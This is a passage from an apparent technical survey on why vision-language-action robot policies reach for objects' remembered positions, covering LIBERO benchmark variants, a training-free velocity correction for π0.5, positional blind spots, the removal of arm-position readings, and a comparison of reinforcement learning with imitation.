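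The main drawback of training on more varied states and layouts is the extra interaction with the environment. Shifting a batch of images takes a little computation and no extra steps. With *K* = 50, Explore-Go uses about 25 steps per episode for exploration that the main agent never trains on, and with PPO it also needs a second agent to do the exploring. Wang and colleagues' drone needed 800 million samples, which took 12 hours on one graphics card. That is feasible in a simulator, but a physical robot could not collect so much experience, and random exploration could damage it. New layouts are even harder to provide outside a simulator, where someone would have to move the gates by hand.

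## Robot policies that reach for remembered positions

Most vision-language-action models, the large robot policies that follow written instructions, learn by imitation. People or planning programs demonstrate a task, and the network learns to reproduce the demonstrated action for each image, without any reward. These models often reach for the place where an object stood in the demonstrations, even when the object has moved, so policies can memorise positions without reinforcement learning.

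Robot policies can learn to reach for remembered positions for a similar reason. If a bottle stands in the same spot in every demonstration, a policy that reaches for the spot reproduces the demonstrations as well as one that reaches for the bottle. The instruction "pick up the bottle" can also become a misleading cue, because it always goes with that spot.

### A benchmark that repeats its training scenes

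LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for these models, has 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, and the objects' starting positions differ from those in training by amounts too small to notice. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, therefore altered the tasks and tested OpenVLA, which succeeds about three quarters of the time on the standard tasks, and π0 and the newer π0.5, which succeed more than 90% of the time.

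When the target object was moved, the arm tended to go to the old location. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object was more than about 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded at up to about 0.4 units. If the units are metres, as is usual in such simulators, these shifts of 20 and 40 centimetres are large on a table but ordinary in a kitchen.

Zhou and colleagues also removed the salad dressing, and the arm still went to the dressing's usual place and grasped at the air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the arm picked it up. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movements as before.

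These last cases are weaker evidence than the cases with moved objects. They are single examples without success rates, and the robot can't complete the task when the object is missing. The demonstrations never showed it what to do then, whereas a policy that had learned to find the bottle could still pick it up from a new place.

### Added objects and moved targets

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene in some tests and moving or turning the target in others. For π0 and four other models, the added objects lowered success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised positions.

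They also take the small effect of added objects as a sign that the models concentrate on the target, but a policy that always reaches for the same spot would ignore added objects too.

When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the camera images, the models' success fell almost to zero, so the models were not replaying fixed movements. Like DQN under sticky actions, they responded to the images they received but could still have memorised where things were.

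The table shows success rates in percent. The scores for π0.5 come from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which took them from another paper.

| Model | Standard test | Objects added or moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 28.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 31.9 | 46.2 | 1.8 |
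| π0 | 94.2 | 68.9 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 74.2 | 31.9 | 56.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 74.2 | 31.2 | 55.2 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 86.0 | 76.6 | 72.0 |

For most of these models, changing the arm's starting pose or the camera reduced performance more than changing the objects did. Fei and colleagues left out tasks that all or most of their baseline models could solve, so the altered tests are harder than a random sample would be.

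They then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra demonstrations, which they made by replaying recorded movements in altered scenes and keeping the successful attempts. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, and from 68.7% to 77.6% with added or moved objects. None of the extra demonstrations had a moved target, because the researchers could not generate those reliably, so the 8.9-point gain with added or moved objects can't come from practice at reaching for targets in new places.

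### Locating the object and reaching elsewhere

A policy that reaches for an object's old position may have failed to locate the object, or may have located it and reached for the old position anyway. Annasamy and Sycara could not tell which had happened with the extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) were able to investigate this question in π0.5.

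In a test from LIBERO-PRO, the target swaps places with another object. Five of the six models tested almost always first closed the gripper at the target's old place, on the wrong object. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the moved target in 42 of 200 episodes.

In the next test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the same place as before, so the image of the scene largely determined where they reached. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes, so in these models the instruction triggered a memorised location.

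The instruction affects π0.5's movements by two routes. It goes to the part of the network that processes the image, which passes its output to the part that produces actions, and it also goes directly to the action part. By a stricter count, which left out places the model could have memorised from another task, the unaltered model reached the moved target in 29 of 200 episodes. Zhang and colleagues found that blocking only the route through the image part reduced this to 0, and blocking only the direct route increased it to 64.

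So π0.5 does locate the moved object and use its location, but the direct route usually sends the arm back to the old position. In the original scenes, the model still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. The standard test could not reveal the fault because both routes lead to the same position in those scenes. π0 never reached the moved target with either route blocked.

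Zhang and colleagues turned this into a remedy that needs no further training. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps, and the network predicts a velocity *v* for each step. The remedy replaces it with

new velocity = v + a × v_g − b × v_d

Here v_g is the contribution of the route through the image. The program measures it by predicting the velocity again with that route blocked and subtracting the result from *v*. It measures v_d, the contribution of the direct route, in the same way. The researchers set *b* to 1, which removes the direct route's contribution completely.

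Suppose the object has moved to the right, and negative velocities point left, towards its old position. The network predicts a velocity of −0.4 normally, −0.9 with the image route blocked and 0.3 with the direct route blocked. Then v_g is 0.5 and v_d is −0.7. With *a* also set to 1, the new velocity is −0.4 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.8, and the arm moves right.

On the suite of tasks with different objects, this raised π0.5's success rate with swapped targets from 16.6% to 40.8%, and performance on the original tasks changed little.

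### Newer models

Later models do better, though how much better depends on the test. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.6% across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus, compared with 84.6% for π0.5. Tasks are still much harder when the target is swapped with another object. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) gives these success rates (%) for swaps in LIBERO's four task suites.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
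|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AtomVLA | 16 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| π0.5 | 20 | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| VPP2 | 54 | 58 | 37 | 20 |

VPP2, the model the paper introduces, does far better than π0.5 in three suites and matches it in the fourth, but it still fails more often than it succeeds in two of the suites. π0 scores 68.9% when LIBERO-Plus adds or moves objects, but almost zero here. One likely reason is that the LIBERO-Plus score covers added objects as well as moved targets. A swap also puts another object in the remembered place, where the gripper can close on it.

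Giving a policy more information about geometry doesn't necessarily help it handle moved objects. *SA-VLA* (2026) gave a model trained by imitation extra features describing the scene's spatial structure. The features raised its success rate by 3.83 percentage points when the camera was moved, but by only 0.52 points when the objects started in different places.

Outside LIBERO, π0 can cope with new positions. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), its success at cleaning a dish fell only from 87% to 85% when the objects' positions and orientations were randomised. ACT, a smaller model, overfitted to the positions in its demonstrations. π0's failure in LIBERO is therefore probably due in part to the narrow demonstrations it was trained on there.

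### Blind spots around an irrelevant object

A policy can also depend on the position of an object that is irrelevant to its task. An, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, moved a single irrelevant object around the table while keeping the target, the instruction and the robot unchanged. Across five models and two benchmarks, the failure rate ranged from 15% to 58%. The failures clustered in particular regions, or "positional blind spots", which an average over the whole table would hide.

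An object in the arm's way could make any policy fail, so some of these failures may be collisions. But the regions differed between models, which suggests that the obstacle alone doesn't explain the failures.

To find the regions using fewer trials, An and colleagues divided the table into 49 cells and ran the policy 20 times with the object in each. They scored each cell with a log-likelihood ratio, which compares how well the results fit a higher failure rate in that cell with how well they fit a single rate across the table. For example, if a policy fails 12 times out of 20 in one cell and 192 times out of 960 elsewhere, the ratio is about 7.4, which means the results are about 1,700 times as likely if the cell has its own failure rate as they are if the rate is the same everywhere.

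To fix this, An and colleagues collected demonstrations with the object in the worst cells and trained the policy further on them. This cut failures by 40% to 85%. On LIBERO, the failure rate fell from 27% to 4% for π0 and from 31% to 16% for π0.5. They did not compare this with training on the same number of demonstrations from randomly chosen cells, so some of the improvement may come from having more data with an extra object on the table.

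### Removing the robot's position readings

Besides images, robot policies usually receive readings of the arm's position, such as the coordinates of its hand. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, removed these readings, much as Gymnasium's *Humanoid* leaves out the torso's horizontal coordinates. They trained π0 on a real robot to put a pen in a holder, keeping the table 80 centimetres high during training, and then changed the height. The results table shows successes out of 30.

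| Position readings | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Included, corrected by hand for the new table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Included, with random noise of up to 5 cm added to the height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Removed | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Removed, with two wide-angle cameras on the wrist | 30 | 30 | 29 |

Correcting the height reading was enough to restore perfect performance, so the policy's reliance on that reading caused the failure.

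The version with random noise is close to a direct test of a random coordinate shift, although the policy learned by imitation. The noise changes the height reading but not the images or the correct movement, so the reading becomes a poor guide to when to close the gripper. Noise of at most 5 centimetres helped a good deal, even though the new heights were 8 and 10 centimetres from the old one. With the wide-angle cameras, the average success rate at the new heights was 63.3% with noise and 98.3% with the readings removed.

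Demonstrations at ten table heights from 75 to 84 centimetres gave only 11.7%. This may be because the reading was still accurate in every demonstration, so the policy could keep relying on it.

Over several tasks, removing the readings raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights, and from 6% to 64% when the researchers moved objects or arms horizontally. Performance in the original positions hardly changed. The method has two conditions:

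- **The policy must output relative movements of the hand**, such as "2 centimetres down". A policy that outputs an absolute target position has to learn where things are. Relative changes in the joint angles don't work either, because the same change at the elbow moves the hand differently depending on the rest of the arm. Policies with absolute hand positions or with either kind of joint angles never succeeded at new heights or positions.
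- **The cameras must show everything the task requires.** With only an overhead camera, success was 22% at new heights and 13% at new horizontal positions. Adding two wide-angle wrist cameras raised these to 98% and 58%.

Removing the overhead camera then raised both figures to 100%. When the researchers moved the pen holder by 20 centimetres, the policy succeeded 80% of the time without the overhead camera and never with it. A wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view is centred on the agent, while the overhead camera stays fixed and shows the moved pen holder in an unfamiliar part of the picture.

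Zhao and colleagues note that a policy without position readings may need further training if the background changes. On a two-armed robot, the idle arm sometimes moved unexpectedly when its camera showed something unfamiliar.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of training on the same model, OpenVLA. The simulated task was to pick up an object and put it on a plate. One policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations generated by a planning program, the point beyond which more demonstrations stopped helping. The other started from 140 demonstrations, then trained with PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for holding the right object and 1 for placing it on the plate.

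Both policies trained with the object and the plate at random positions within a rectangle. In the test with unseen positions, the object and the plate were in a frame-shaped area around that rectangle. These are success rates in percent.

| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Object and plate outside the training area | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Arm starts in a new pose | 33.9 | 79.7 |
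| Object moves to a new place during the episode | 28.6 | 74.5 |

Part of the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning was already present in the training conditions, but imitation also lost more when positions changed. With the object and plate outside the training area, imitation kept 73% of its original success rate and reinforcement learning kept 86%. When the object moved during the episode, imitation kept 37% and reinforcement learning kept 79%.

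Liu and colleagues attribute this to the range of situations each policy encountered in training. The planning program's demonstrations follow similar paths and probably never include a missed grasp, so the policy that imitated them carried on after a missed grasp as if it had succeeded. The policy trained with PPO made its own mistakes, was rewarded for recovering from them, and covered more of the workspace. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment tested only one kind of task, in simulation, and demonstrations by people might have been more varied.

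*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later reproduced the result. It obtained a better imitation policy from 2,000 demonstrations by stopping training early, but that policy was still clearly worse than one trained with reinforcement learning.

Part of imitation learning's disadvantage may come from how it scores actions. OpenVLA chooses each component of a movement from 256 possible values, and ordinary imitation training counts only the demonstrated value as correct, even if a neighbouring value would work just as well. *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026) reports that after a plate was shifted, an ordinary imitation policy often still moved towards its old location. A policy whose training also accepted nearby actions adapted better.

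Reinforcement learning doesn't always stop a policy from reaching for remembered positions. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with further training on rewards for success. Fei and colleagues found that both models scored 74.2% with added or moved objects, and that RIPT-VLA was slightly worse when the arm started in a new pose. If the objects stay in their usual places during training, as they do in the standard LIBERO tasks, a policy that reaches for those places gets full reward, just as running to the end of the level did when CoinRun's coin was always there. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the object and plate were in new places in every episode, so the policy could not get its reward by going to one spot.
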